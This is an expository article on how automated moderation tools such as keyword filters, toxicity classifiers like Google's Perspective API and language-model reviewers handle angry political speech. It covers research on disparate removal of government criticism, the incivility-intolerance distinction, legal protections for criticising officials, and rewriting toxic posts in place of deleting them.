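# Automated moderation of angry political speech and the risk to legitimate criticism of government

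## How moderation systems judge angry posts, and what protection political criticism has

Content moderation means checking what people post online against a set of rules and acting on the posts that break them. Social media companies moderate posts on their services, newspapers moderate the comments under their articles, and public agencies moderate the pages they run. Large platforms have too many posts for people to read, so these organizations rely on software to find hostile language. In many cases the software also determines what happens to it.

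Political criticism, meaning speech that attacks or disputes public officials, public bodies or their policies, is often hostile. People who have lost a benefit, or who think a minister has lied to them, do not usually write about it calmly. A system that treats an angry tone as a warning sign will make more of its mistakes on angry posts. If critics of the government are angrier than its supporters, they will lose more of their legitimate posts, even though nobody intended it. But leaving hostile posts up also reduces political speech, because abuse and threats drive other people out of politics.

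### From detection to appeal

The crudest tool for detecting abusive comments is the keyword filter, which hides any comment containing a word on its list. A filter that lists "kill" hides death threats, but also comments urging senators to kill a bill. Editors and moderators at two large Brazilian news outlets, interviewed for *Beyond Incivility* (Rossini, 2022), said that word lists were the only tool Facebook gave page owners for moderating in bulk.

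A classifier is a program that learns from examples people have labelled, then sorts new posts into categories or gives them scores. One common score, the toxicity score, runs from 0 to 1 and estimates how likely readers are to find a text toxic. Someone has to choose a threshold, the score above which the system acts on a post. Lowering the threshold catches more posts that break the rules, but also more that don't. Raising it catches fewer of both. As long as the classifier makes mistakes, choosing a threshold means deciding whether to miss more posts that break the rules or act on more that don't.

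A language-model reviewer is a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, that reads a post together with a written policy and decides whether the post breaks it. In *Beyond Hate*, Herrmann, Eder and colleagues (2026) tested a bare version in which they gave models a meme and a prompt asking whether it was "Hateful" or "Neutral", and used the answer as the verdict. A platform can change the rule a language-model reviewer applies by rewriting the policy, whereas a classifier usually needs new labelled examples. Platforms also depend on users to report posts.

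Once a system has flagged a post, the platform can remove it, hide it, attach a warning to it or suspend its author. It can also downrank the post, which means showing it to fewer people or lower in the feed. Authors often receive a notice when a post is removed, but a hidden comment may stay visible to the person who wrote it, and an author can hardly tell downranking from a lack of interest. The last step is appeal, in which the author asks for a second decision. People do not appeal against measures they haven't noticed, so a platform that estimates its error rate from successful appeals will underestimate it. Appeals can also take too long to help, since a post about a vote has lost most of its use if it reappears a week after the vote.

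A false positive is a post that a system flags although it breaks no rule, and a false negative is a post that breaks a rule but is not flagged. Both terms take the rule as given. If a platform forbids rude language, deleting a rude complaint about the tax office is a correct decision and does not appear in the error statistics, however much political speech such decisions remove. Critics of moderation worry about more than over-removal in the strict sense, which means taking down speech that neither the law nor the platform's own rules forbid.

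### A worked example

A hypothetical example shows how a filter with no information about political opinion can still affect one side more than the other. Suppose users write 100,000 posts about a government policy, of which 2,000 contain threats or hate, 10,000 are angry but within the rules, and 88,000 are calm. The filter catches 90% of the posts with threats or hate, but it also wrongly flags 8% of the angry posts and 0.5% of the calm ones.

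| Kind of post | Posts | Share flagged | Flagged posts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Threats or hate | 2,000 | 90% | 1,800 |
| Angry but allowed | 10,000 | 8% | 800 |
| Calm | 88,000 | 0.5% | 440 |
| All | 100,000 | 3.04% | 3,040 |

Of the 3,040 flagged posts, 1,240 (41%) broke no rule. Yet the filter handles 98.6% of all posts correctly, and a company could quote that figure in good faith. Both figures are correct because allowed posts outnumber forbidden ones by 49 to 1, so even a small error rate among allowed posts produces many wrongly flagged ones. If threats and hate were ten times rarer and the filter stayed the same, about 87% of the flagged posts would break no rule.

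Now divide the allowed posts by viewpoint. Suppose that 80% of the angry ones and 40% of the calm ones criticise the government.

| Allowed posts | Angry | Calm | Wrongly flagged | Share lost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Critical of the government | 8,000 | 35,200 | 640 + 176 = 816 | 1.9% |
| Other | 2,000 | 52,800 | 160 + 264 = 424 | 0.8% |

Critical posts disappear at more than twice the rate of the others, although every angry post ran the same 8% risk whichever side it took. The difference comes from the mix. About 18.5% of the allowed critical posts are angry, against 3.6% of the rest. The gap between the two loss rates is a product:

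(angry share among critical posts − angry share among other posts) × (error rate on angry posts − error rate on calm posts)

With these numbers, that is 14.9% × 7.5%, or about 1.1 percentage points. The effect would vanish if critics and supporters were equally angry, which would make the left-hand bracket zero, or if the filter erred equally often on angry and calm posts, which would make the right-hand bracket zero. If the government's supporters were angrier, as they might be after a court struck down a policy they liked, the filter would err more often on their posts than on critics' posts.

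The example simplifies in two ways. First, it counts every flagged post as lost. If human reviewers restored half of the wrongly flagged posts on each side, both loss rates would halve, but their ratio would stay the same. Second, it assumes that the filter errs equally often on angry critics and angry supporters. A classifier trained on labels that treated one side's slogans as hostile would add a further bias against that side.

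Algan, Davoine and colleagues (2025), in *Emotions and Policy Views*, found that negative emotions, especially anger, rose sharply in citizens' posts and party messages about policy between 2013 and 2024. More anger means more wrongly flagged posts, but if anger rises equally on all sides, the errors do not fall more heavily on one of them. Oh and Downey (2024), in *Does Algorithmic Content Moderation Promote Democratic Discourse?*, ran a toxicity classifier over millions of tweets about abortion in Ireland and the United States, and supporters of abortion rights scored higher than opponents in both countries. However, supporting abortion rights is a stance on an issue, which is different from opposing a government.

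### Incivility, intolerance and threats

The example assumed that someone had already separated angry posts from forbidden ones. Researchers have argued for two decades about how to do that.

In *Democracy online*, Papacharissi (2004) made an early attempt to separate bad manners from harm to democracy. She and her coders read 268 messages from ten political newsgroups, the discussion boards of the early internet. They counted a message as impolite if it contained features such as name-calling, vulgarity, sarcasm or words in capitals. They counted it as uncivil if it threatened democracy (for instance, by proposing to overthrow an elected government by force), assigned stereotypes, or threatened other people's rights, such as their freedom to speak. They found that 22% of the messages were impolite and 14% uncivil, but only 17 messages were both, which showed that rudeness and harm overlap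 less than one might expect. The test would still make a poor rule for deletion, since even a mild label such as "liberal" could count as a stereotype.

Rossini kept the distinction but changed the names, and several later researchers have followed her. She uses "incivility" for a rude, insulting or profane manner of speaking that doesn't deny anyone's rights or safety. "Intolerance" is speech that denies people equal rights or standing because of who they are or what they believe. Rossini tells the two apart by imagining a comment without its swearing or name-calling. An uncivil comment would become civil and keep its substance, while an intolerant one would still be intolerant. One of her examples of intolerance, the claim that people on welfare should not be allowed to vote, contains no rude words to remove.

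Her coders applied this to 12,330 Brazilian comments on political news stories from 2015, taken from Facebook and news sites. They judged 37.8% uncivil and 7.8% intolerant, and 48% of the intolerant comments were civil in tone. A filter that removed every uncivil comment and nothing else would have deleted about 4,660 comments, roughly nine in ten of them free of intolerance, and left up almost half of the intolerant ones. It would also have removed a good deal of argument, because people who gave reasons for their opinions were about 61% more likely to be uncivil. Intolerant comments tended to give fewer reasons.

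Rossini concludes that intolerance flourishes where everyone agrees, but her statistical model found no significant relationship between disagreement and intolerance. She also studied the comments without measuring their effect on readers, so the claim that intolerance does more damage than incivility rests on democratic theory.

Violent threats need their own category. Rossini files them under intolerance, but a person can threaten to shoot a minister without mentioning the minister's religion or sex. Pradel, Zilinsky and colleagues (2024), in *Toxic Speech and Limited Demand for Content Moderation on Social Media*, treat incivility, intolerance and violent threats separately and asked Americans what platforms should do about each. In two experiments with 5,130 and 3,734 participants, a majority favored removing the post or suspending the account only for violent threats against minority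 groups, and that majority was narrow. Support for acting against incivility or intolerance was very low. Ordinary users would apparently tolerate more than most of the scholars would. However, the participants were judging as onlookers, and the people targeted may see it differently.

The categories used to train a moderation model can affect the mistakes it makes. Herrmann and colleagues relabelled 2,030 memes from a standard test set whose original labels recorded only whether a meme was hateful. They classed 13% as uncivil but tolerant and 6% as civil but intolerant. Models trained on the original labels mostly erred by missing harmful memes, although the usual worry is over-removal. For one model, the share of harmful memes it missed exceeded the share of harmless memes it flagged by 74 percentage points. Training with the finer labels reduced the gap to 42 points. Coarse labels therefore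 do not necessarily make a system remove too much. But a low overall false positive rate can hide a much higher one on angry posts, as the worked example shows, and memes from a test set are quite different from complaints about a government.

### The dispute over civility

Separating tone from substance doesn't settle whether an angry tone deserves any protection. A platform might agree with everything Rossini says and still prefer its users to be polite.

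The classic argument for civility, which Oh and Downey trace to the philosopher John Rawls, is that people who will never agree about values can share a political community only if they listen to one another and make reasonable accommodations. By being courteous, people show their opponents that they still belong. Oh and Downey contrast this argument with the work of thinkers such as Linda Zerilli and Iris Marion Young, who see civility as a means of exclusion. In their view, elites decide what counts as civil, and people with grievances are dismissed for their manner before anyone has considered the complaint. Oh and Downey side with these critics and conclude that automated moderation should look for intolerance and hate speech and leave rudeness alone.

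*The Aptness of Anger* (Srinivasan, 2018) argues that anger can be apt even when it is counterproductive. Srinivasan begins with a 1965 debate in which the conservative editor William F. Buckley conceded much of what the writer James Baldwin said about racial injustice, but advised against dwelling on it because black anger would only meet white violence. Martha Nussbaum and Glen Pettigrove have made more sympathetic versions of this case, arguing that anger alienates possible allies, aggravates conflict and so gets in the way of justice. Srinivasan grants, for the sake of argument, that anger generally makes things worse. But anger presents its object as a moral wrong, and she considers it apt when the wrong is real, the angry person knows of it and is angry for that reason, and the anger is proportionate. In her view, anyone who tells victims of injustice to calm down for their own good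 has to explain why prudence should outweigh a fitting response. She argues that having to choose between prudence and apt anger is itself an injustice, which she calls affective injustice.

A platform might answer that it restricts only what people write, not what they feel. Srinivasan and Law (2026) address that reply in an interview also called *The Aptness of Anger*. Srinivasan says that part of being angry is behaving angrily. Staying outwardly calm takes training, which nonviolent movements give their members but most people alone with a phone have not had. She also stresses that plenty of anger is not apt, because it responds to no real wrong or is aimed at the wrong people. Whether anger is apt depends on facts that are not in the post, so a classifier that scores the wording cannot judge it. Her argument supports leaving room for anger in general, but it offers no way to decide which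 angry posts to keep.

There is also evidence that anger brings people into politics. In *Election night's alright for fighting*, Valentino, Brader and colleagues (2011) asked participants to recall something from the last presidential campaign that had made them angry, anxious or enthusiastic, then asked about five activities ranging from wearing a button to donating money. Anger raised participation by nearly a third, according to a University of Michigan release, *Anger motivates people to vote, study shows* (2011), and the other two emotions did not. Later work has narrowed the finding. In *Reassessing the Effects of Emotions on Turnout*, Phillips and Plutzer (2023) point out that answers given minutes after such an exercise may not predict what people do months later. They matched four surveys of 1,000 Americans each to official voting records for the 2018 midterm elections. Worry raised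 turnout, while the effect of anger depended on what had provoked it, because emotions about politics affected turnout but emotions about news stories did not. Neither study tested whether writing an angry post makes people more likely to vote.

On the other side, there is evidence that some politicians respond to public hostility by withdrawing from public life. The Inter-Parliamentary Union (IPU), the world organisation of national parliaments, surveyed 519 members of parliament for *When the public turns hostile* (2026). *Political violence against MPs rising worldwide* (de Bray, 2026) reports that 71% had experienced violence from the public, which the survey defines to include online abuse. Many told the IPU (2026) that they censor themselves and avoid some public appearances, and the BGIPU, its British branch, adds that some quit.

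In a German study, researchers at the Technical University of Munich (TUM) and the organisation HateAid questioned 1,114 politically active people, more than half of whom had experienced what the study calls digital violence. HateAid (2025) reports that 66% of the affected women and 53% of the affected men had cut back their use of social media. The research institute bidt adds that 49% of affected women and 30% of affected men had at least sometimes considered turning down a position for fear of more hostility. According to TUM, 22% of the women and 10% of the men were thinking of leaving politics altogether. These figures don't show how much of the retreat a rule against threats alone would prevent, because "digital violence" is a collective term and people who consider leaving may not do so. But the share was higher among women in all three comparisons, and the University of Basel's *Online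 abuse pushes women out of politics* (2025) likewise reports that sexist harassment discourages young women from getting involved.

To some extent the two camps are talking about different speech. Zerilli and Srinivasan defend anger at injustice and at those with power, while the surveys describe abuse aimed at individuals. But a politician is both a holder of power and an individual, and a hundred insults, each tolerable as political criticism, may wear a person down as much as one threat. A filter that judges posts one at a time cannot detect this cumulative effect. In *Civility and Formality* (2014), the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron thinks that rudeness and outrage are sometimes what a situation requires, but also that American politics badly needs more civility. If he is right, the case for a uniform rule on tone is weak, whether the rule permits anger or forbids it.

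### What the law protects

Courts have been deciding which angry speech to allow for much longer than platforms have, and they have generally given speakers wide latitude when the target is a public official.

In the United States, the leading case is *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964). A city commissioner in Montgomery, Alabama, had won $500,000 over a civil-rights advertisement that contained some factual errors. The Supreme Court overturned the award. It held that public officials can win damages for false statements about their official conduct only if they prove that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. The Court reasoned that debate on public issues should be "uninhibited, robust, and wide-open", and that punishing honest mistakes would lead people to keep true criticism to themselves. Lawyers use the term "chilling effect" for cases where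 fear of a penalty leads people to withhold lawful speech.

In *Watts v. United States* (1969), a young man had said at a rally against the draft that if the army ever made him carry a rifle, the first man he wanted in his sights was President Johnson. The Supreme Court called this political hyperbole, not a true threat. It considered the setting, the "if" in the sentence and the audience's laughter, none of which a keyword filter detects.

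Two years later, *Cohen v. California* (1971) extended protection to profanity. Paul Cohen had worn a jacket with a profane slogan against the draft in a Los Angeles courthouse, and California had convicted him of disturbing the peace. The Court reversed the conviction. It reasoned that people choose words for their emotional force as well as their literal meaning, and that a government allowed to forbid particular words can easily end up suppressing the ideas they express. Critics now raise a similar objection to filters for tone.

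European human-rights law gives political criticism similar protection but allows more exceptions. In *Lingens v. Austria* (1986), the European Court of Human Rights found that Austria had violated a journalist's freedom of expression by fining him for accusing the chancellor of the "basest opportunism". The Court held that politicians must tolerate more criticism than private citizens, and that nobody can be required to prove the truth of a value judgment. In *Castells v. Spain* (1992), Spain had convicted an opposition senator of insulting the government after he accused it of complicity in killings in the Basque Country. The Court said that the limits of permissible criticism are wider for a government than for a private citizen, or even a politician. It left states free to punish accusations that are baseless or made in bad faith, provided that they do not overreact.

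The UN Human Rights Committee interprets the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, the main global treaty on the subject. Its General Comment 34 (2011) states that insulting a public figure is not by itself enough to justify a penalty, and that even heads of state are legitimate targets of criticism. Any restriction on expression must have a basis in law and be necessary and proportionate to a legitimate aim. The comment is an authoritative interpretation of the treaty, but no court can enforce it directly.

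These protections restrain states. The First Amendment, on which *Sullivan*, *Watts* and *Cohen* rest, binds American governments but not private companies. *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) concerned Florida and Texas laws that limited how large platforms may moderate posts, passed partly out of a belief that the platforms were suppressing conservatives. The Supreme Court sent both cases back to the lower courts for fuller analysis, but its majority wrote that choosing and arranging the posts in a feed is itself protected expression, and that a state may not interfere with it to improve the balance of views. A federal statute, Section 230, also shields platforms from liability for what users write while letting them moderate as they see fit, as Pradel and colleagues explain. A platform may therefore delete the same sentence for which the Court refused to let the government punish Watts. Its author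 would have no First Amendment claim against the company, but might well have one against a public agency that hid the sentence on its own page.

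## Google's Perspective API and the removal of toxic political tweets

Perspective has been the standard toxicity classifier for years. Jigsaw, a unit of Google, has offered it free since 2017. It is an API, an interface through which a website's software submits a comment and receives a toxicity score. Habibi, Hovy and Schwarz (2026) note in *The Content Moderator's Dilemma* that several platforms use it for moderation, and the Spanish newspaper *El País* has used it on readers' comments. Academics have also used it, and much of the evidence on how toxicity classifiers score political speech comes from Perspective.

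### What the score measures

Narimanzadeh, Badie-Modiri and colleagues (2025) report in *Incivility in Public Health Policy Discussions Spills Over to Public Engagement* that Perspective was trained on comments from online forums, including Wikipedia's talk pages, where editors argue about articles, and the comments section of the *New York Times*. Between three and ten crowd workers labelled each comment. Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as one that is "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and likely to make people leave a discussion. Besides toxicity, Perspective returns separate scores for severe toxicity, identity attacks, insults, profanity and threats.

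Habibi and colleagues interpret a toxicity score of 0.8 to mean that about 80% of users would call the comment toxic. But *Bye Bye Perspective API* (2026), a position paper prompted by the service's closure, describes the score as uncalibrated, which means that 0.8 need not correspond to 80% of readers. It also criticises the use of ad hoc thresholds to turn scores into yes-or-no verdicts. If the score is uncalibrated, a platform that deletes everything above 0.8 cannot justify that threshold by saying that four in five readers would call the deleted comments toxic.

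Perspective's definition of toxicity is the more serious problem for political speech, because it doesn't consider whether a comment threatens anyone or denies anyone's rights. "Rude" and "disrespectful" describe manner. "Unreasonable" might also cover content, but a proposal to take the vote away from a minority can sound reasonable to a reader outside that minority. The last part of the definition does include the harm that worries people who study abuse in politics, that hostility drives others away. But it doesn't specify who leaves or why, and someone may leave a discussion because of swearing but stay through the proposal about the vote.

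Another problem is that Perspective's training data include comments from Wikipedia talk pages, where the target of a rude comment is usually another editor, who is reading and may well leave the discussion. Ministers usually aren't in the discussion when people are rude about them. Perspective's definition treats both kinds of comment alike, although most courts and most theories of free speech would not.

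Habibi and colleagues quote two tweets that show how Perspective can score criticism of a government higher than hostility to minorities. One swears at the Mexican government and Enrique Peña Nieto, the country's president from 2012 to 2018, calls them pigs and accuses them of ruining a beautiful country. Perspective scored it 0.99. The other suggests putting all of Obama's people on an island together, and lists gay people, black people and Mexicans among them. It scored 0.57. A platform with a threshold of 0.8 would delete the first tweet and keep the second. Two examples can't establish how Perspective scores such tweets on average. The same set also includes an antisemitic tweet that scored 0.89 and an anti-Muslim one that scored 0.91, so Perspective does detect hatred, at least when the wording is crude.

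A different definition produces different labels. The memes that Herrmann and colleagues relabelled came from a collection whose creators had defined hate by its content, as an attack on people for characteristics such as race or religion. The original labels agreed with the new labels for intolerance on 89% of the memes and with those for incivility on 80%, so they mostly followed content. But only 35% of the 63 memes that tried to delegitimise political opponents or called for their elimination were originally labelled hateful, compared with more than 90% of the racist memes. A platform that switched from policing rudeness to policing hate, defined this way, would leave a good part of the abuse of politicians untouched.

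It is also unclear how many readers want toxic comments removed. In Barnoy's *Hybrid Moderation in Practice* (2026), 863 registered users of an American publisher's comment sections judged real comments from five categories: violence, hate speech, personal attacks, sexual explicitness and the exposure of private information. In 8,588 decisions, they chose to publish about two thirds of the comments. Their choices were closer to those of the publisher's AI system than to those of its professional moderators, and the disagreements were sharpest over hate speech. These results fit the tolerance that Pradel and colleagues found among Americans in general. But registered users are people who stayed, so they are a poor sample for learning whom the comments drove away.

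Perspective will close on 31 December 2026. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* attributes the closure to advances in AI and lower demand for a separate tool of this kind. Jigsaw is not helping users migrate. Some will move to language-model reviewers. On the support forum of Discourse, which makes software for online communities, people who ask about the old Perspective plugin are advised to use a language-model feature that each community can adapt to its needs. Other users may want a tool that works as before, and Vettly's *Perspective API shutting down in 2026*, an advertisement, promises a drop-in replacement with the same categories, running on OpenAI's moderation model.

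Perspective's way of sorting speech may therefore outlast the service. *Bye Bye Perspective API* points out that developers have used Perspective both to filter language models' training text and to evaluate the finished models, so its errors may compound. The paper comes with Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts, which will let researchers keep studying the tool after it closes. The tests around Meta's switch to language models address how well newer moderation models handle political posts.

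### Whose posts score higher

Oh and Downey ran the Perspective classifier on tweets about abortion. They gathered more than 1.8 million tweets from Ireland in 2018, the year of the referendum on the constitutional ban, and more than 6 million from the United States in 2020. They used word lists to identify uncivil and intolerant tweets, and software to estimate each author's gender and position on abortion. They compared the results with Perspective's scores.

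Perspective's scores followed incivility much more than intolerance. Besides the higher scores of abortion-rights supporters, Oh and Downey found that women scored higher than men in both countries. Perspective caught intolerance mainly when a tweet contained slurs or openly hateful terms, and it missed many misogynistic, homophobic and transphobic tweets phrased as quasi-academic argument, humour or satire. Oh and Downey think that anyone who wants to use AI against hate speech must first show that it works reliably, and on their evidence Perspective did not.

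The word lists are a weak point because a list of rude words and a classifier that reacts to rude words will tend to agree, regardless of how a human reader would judge the tweets. Software that guesses people's gender also makes mistakes. A higher score leads to removal only if it crosses a set threshold, so a difference in average scores does not necessarily mean a similar difference in deleted posts.

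The higher-scoring side in the United States opposed the Trump administration, but in Ireland Prime Minister Leo Varadkar campaigned for the higher-scoring side. If Perspective favoured those in power, the side Varadkar supported should have scored lower. According to Oh and Downey, supporters of the higher-scoring side in both countries were angry at an injustice, which is the mechanism in the worked example.

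In an earlier study, *From Toxicity in Online Comments to Incivility in American News*, Hede, Agarwal and colleagues (2021) tested Perspective on political television. They used transcripts from February 2019 of *PBS NewsHour*, Rachel Maddow's show on MSNBC and Sean Hannity's on Fox News. Two raters scored each of 219 excerpts for rudeness, hostility, quarrelsomeness and agitation, on a scale where 10 was the least civil. Fox averaged 7.1, MSNBC 5.0 and PBS 3.9. Perspective also ranked Fox worst, but it rated PBS as slightly more toxic than MSNBC.

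Sarcasm explains part of the error. In one MSNBC excerpt, the speaker remarks that the president doesn't read, recommends two sections of the Constitution to him and calls him "his majesty". The raters scored it 7.75 out of 10 for incivility, but Perspective scored it 0.15 out of 1. A practised broadcaster can insult a president and stay far below any threshold, while a viewer who says the same thing with a swear word may exceed it. Toxicity filters probably have a greater effect on people who are less skilled at expressing insults in polite language.

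Ordinary vocabulary caused the other part of the error. Hede and colleagues put each of 2,671 words from the programmes into five harmless sentences, such as one about writing the word on a page. For some inoffensive words, including "Muslim", "gay", "women", "kill", "shooting" and "hypocrisy", at least one of the five sentences scored 0.5 or more. "Hypocrisy" is hard to avoid in sustained criticism of a politician. A further 325 inoffensive words, among them "president", "police", "voters", "Democrats" and "Republicans", raised the score by less. Words qualified for this second group at roughly 0.11, against an average of 0.09, so no single one would get a post deleted, but several together might push an angry post's score high enough for removal.

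Hede and colleagues were testing whether Perspective could measure the civility of news, which Jigsaw had not designed it to do. It did better at its intended job. Only one of the excerpts that people rated as civil or borderline scored above 0.5. The version they tested is also out of date. Narimanzadeh and colleagues used a newer one, based on a model design from 2022. The findings of Hede and colleagues are now mainly of historical interest, but they explain why researchers distrust toxicity scores for political text.

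Narimanzadeh and colleagues scored the toxicity of 38.4 million tweets about climate change from February 2019 to August 2021. Tweets that also mentioned Anthony Fauci, the American president's chief medical adviser for part of that time, were significantly more likely to be toxic. Mentions of COVID-19 had a similar effect, even among tweets by the same account. In the first months of the pandemic, climate tweets that mentioned the virus scored about 0.1 on average, the same as the others. From June 2020 they scored higher, as the response to the virus turned into a partisan dispute. A platform with a fixed threshold would have removed a growing share of these tweets just as the policy became controversial. Some of them were surely abuse of Fauci that many platforms would want to remove, but the scores cannot separate that abuse from criticism of his advice.

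*Mapping Election Toxicity on Social Media across Issue, Ideology, and Psychosocial Dimensions* (Cao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) has the same limitation, although it uses OpenAI's moderation model instead of Perspective. The study covers 726,566 original posts on X from the five weeks around the American election of November 2024. Language models sorted the posts by issue and political leaning. The moderation model flagged 15.2% of all posts, ranging from 5.2% for climate change and 5.6% for the economy to 57.8% for violent crime. It flagged 18.9% of left-leaning posts, 21.4% of right-leaning posts and 4.0% of posts without a clear leaning.

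| Issue | Left-leaning posts flagged | Right-leaning posts flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Violent crime | 47.8% | 65.8% |
| Race and gender inequality | 38.9% | 47.4% |
| Immigration | 18.5% | 36.8% |
| Abortion | 17.5% | 34.0% |
| Foreign policy | 27.4% | 28.7% |
| Democracy | 12.8% | 15.3% |
| Healthcare and welfare | 11.7% | 13.7% |
| Economy | 9.4% | 8.8% |

The result for abortion is the reverse of what Oh and Downey found. However, left and right are only rough stand-ins for the two sides of that debate, and the two studies differed in year, sample and classifier. One possible reason for the reversal is that OpenAI's model has a category for violence, and opponents of abortion often describe it as killing. Cao and colleagues warn that such models may confuse descriptions of violence with hostility, which would also help to explain the very high figure for violent crime. Neither study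 proves that toxicity classifiers are biased against one political camp, since the bias can change direction with the tool and the topic.

A Democrat was president in those weeks, so the right-leaning posts must have included a good deal of criticism of the government. But Cao and colleagues could not tell whether a hostile post was aimed at a public figure, a private person or a social group, so their results don't show whether the model flagged the government's critics more often than its supporters. A high rate for posts about immigration, for example, might reflect attacks on the Biden administration's border policy or attacks on immigrants.

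### What disappears along with the toxic tweets

Habibi and colleagues studied how a whole debate would change if a platform acted on toxicity scores. They used a sample of American Twitter users whom earlier researchers had found by generating random account numbers. They collected about 400 million of these users' tweets, posted between 2014 and early 2022, trained a classifier to pick out the political ones, and drew 5 million of those at random. They then scored each tweet with three toxicity models: Perspective, the open-source package Detoxify and OpenAI's moderation model. The scores broadly agreed, with a correlation of 0.85 between Perspective and Detoxify and 0.72 between Perspective and OpenAI's model. The main results use Perspective's scores.

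To measure change in content, they turned every tweet into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text. A language model trained on 850 million tweets produced 768 numbers for each one. Texts with similar meanings receive similar numbers even if they share few words, as with a sentence about a CEO who resigned yesterday and one about a chief executive who stepped down last night. Each tweet becomes a point in a space with 768 dimensions, and the debate becomes a cloud of 5 million points. Deleting tweets changes the cloud, and the Bhattacharyya distance, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions, captures by how much:

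D = ⅛ (μ₁ − μ₂)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (μ₁ − μ₂) + ½ ln [ det Σ / √(det Σ₁ × det Σ₂) ], where Σ = (Σ₁ + Σ₂) / 2

Here μ₁ is the centre of the cloud before the deletion and μ₂ the centre afterwards. Σ₁ and Σ₂ are the covariance matrices, tables that record how widely the points spread in each dimension and how the dimensions vary together, and Σ is their average. The first term measures how far the centre has moved. The superscript T turns a column of numbers into a row, so that the multiplication gives a single number, and Σ⁻¹ makes a movement count for more in directions where the cloud is narrow. The second term measures the change in spread. The determinant, det, condenses a covariance matrix into one number that reflects the volume of the cloud. If the spread stays the same, the fraction equals 1 and its logarithm is 0. With only one dimension and a centre that stays put, a fall in variance from 1 to 0.5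 would give a distance of about 0.03. (The working paper prints the second term without the logarithm, but two identical clouds would then be 0.5 apart instead of 0.)

The formula assumes that the points follow a bell-shaped distribution in all directions, which they appear to do. It also treats all content as equally valuable. This is useful in a study of moderation because nobody has to decide which opinions deserve to be kept, but it also has a drawback, discussed below.

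Habibi and colleagues then deleted every tweet above a given toxicity score. A threshold of 0.9 removed 1% of the tweets, 0.8 removed 3%, and 0.5 removed 10%. The distance grew as the threshold fell. As a control, they deleted the same number of tweets at random, and the distance stayed at practically zero, so the change came from the kind of tweets removed.

At a threshold of 0.8, the Bhattacharyya distance was about 0.07. (The paper's text gives 0.7, but its charts show 0.07.) This distance is the negative logarithm of a measure of overlap that runs from 0 to 1, so 0.07 corresponds to an overlap of about 0.93. To give a better sense of scale, the researchers sorted the tweets into 67 topics with a topic model, a program that groups texts by subject. Averaged over 25 draws, deleting four topics chosen at random changed the cloud about as much as deleting the toxic tweets, but it removed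 twice as many tweets (6% instead of 3%).

The four topics serve only as a unit for measuring the distortion. No topic disappeared from the filtered debate, and even in the most affected one, only about a tenth of the tweets scored above 0.8. The effect looks smaller against a second benchmark. Habibi and colleagues also deleted the tweets farthest from the centre of the cloud, which causes close to the greatest distortion possible for a given number of deletions. Removing toxic tweets produced about 20% of that distortion.

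About 96% of the distance came from the second term of the formula and 4% from the first. This means the centre of the debate hardly moved, but the remaining tweets resembled one another more. Habibi and colleagues take this to mean that the filter removes outliers, which they understand as positions people seldom express, and they consider that a loss for the plurality of speech. They may be right, but a tweet can also be an outlier because it consists of an unusual string of abuse.

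The most affected topic was insults, which Habibi and colleagues describe as including insults against political figures, followed by racism and Trump. The top twenty also included the president, vice presidents, Biden, impeachment, the police, prisons, protests and the Black Lives Matter movement. The topics on taxes, healthcare, the budget, Congress and government in general did not make the list. This kind of filter seems to affect arguments about race and people in power more than arguments about policy, which fits the low rates for the economy and healthcare in Cao and colleagues' data. Leaving out the insults topic made almost no difference to the distance, so the overall result did not depend on it.

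Deleting toxic tweets might change the cloud only because it removes toxic language, which is what the platform wanted. To test this, Habibi and colleagues removed toxicity from the embeddings. They had a language model write milder versions of highly toxic tweets, then compared each pair to find the ten directions in the space that best captured the difference. They flattened the cloud along those directions, so that a tweet's position no longer reflected how toxic it was. Deleting the toxic tweets still changed the cloud substantially, though somewhat less than before. A second method of removing toxicity gave similar results. Some traces of tone may survive, since the procedure can only remove what shows up as a straight line in the space. Still, the finding makes it unlikely that swearing alone explains the distortion, and suggests that the toxic tweets were partly about different things.

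The pattern also held with the other two toxicity models, with other embeddings, with tweets weighted by how often people shared them, and with German and Italian tweets. The method looks robust, but it is less certain how well the findings apply to real platforms.

The tweets had already been through Twitter's own moderation. Posts that Twitter had deleted are missing, and so are the accounts that had disappeared by early 2022, about 13% of the original sample. The study therefore measures the effect of filtering beyond what Twitter already did. If Twitter had already removed many of the worst threats and slurs, a larger share of the tweets scoring above 0.8 would be merely rude than in an unmoderated stream, and the simulation would overstate the harm of using the filter without prior moderation.

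The removal was also simulated, so users could not react to it. On a real platform, some people would tone down their language to avoid deletion, and others might speak up because the platform had become less hostile. Habibi and colleagues deliberately left out such reactions to isolate the immediate effect, but the case for moderation depends largely on them. A debate that loses 3% of its tweets but gains new participants could become more varied, and the simulation could not show this.

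The third limit matters most for political criticism. The Bhattacharyya distance does not indicate which way content has shifted, so it would rise whether a filter deleted only attacks on the president or only praise. Habibi and colleagues acknowledge that it registers a change in content without showing where or why the change occurred. The list of topics helps a little, but a tweet about Trump can come from an admirer who is furious with his opponents. To find out whether critics lose more tweets than supporters, someone would have to label the tweets by their attitude to the government of the day and compare the two loss rates, as in the worked example. Neither Habibi and colleagues nor Cao and colleagues did this, so their results make a disproportionate loss of criticism plausible but do not demonstrate it.

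### Rewriting angry posts instead of removing them

Habibi and colleagues propose having a language model rewrite the post in milder words instead of deleting it. They tested this on tweets that scored above 0.5, using GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. They instructed the model to make minimal changes and preserve the original's wording, content, style and tone. As an example, they gave it a profane complaint that the system is broken and that "they" can do what they want, along with a rewrite that removed only the profanity.

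Rewriting the toxic tweets lowered their average toxicity from 0.71 to 0.26. It also distorted the cloud less than deleting them did, and the advantage grew at lower thresholds, where more of the tweets contained something besides abuse. Rewriting helped least in topics where toxic language was common and closely tied to the subject's vocabulary. The researchers also trained models to predict likes and retweets, and these predicted slightly more of both for the rewritten tweets than the originals had received. If that held in practice, a critic might reach more people with the milder version. Habibi and colleagues would still expect platforms to remove rather than rewrite some tweets, such as direct threats and defamation.

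It is harder to establish whether a rewritten post keeps its author's meaning. The researchers report an average cosine similarity of 0.97 between originals and rewrites, where 1 means that two embeddings point in exactly the same direction. But any two tweets in the sample had a similarity of about 0.7 on average, so the usable range of the scale is narrower than it looks. The model was also told to keep most of the words, and sentences that share most of their words usually get similar embeddings, even when the few words that differ are essential to the meaning.

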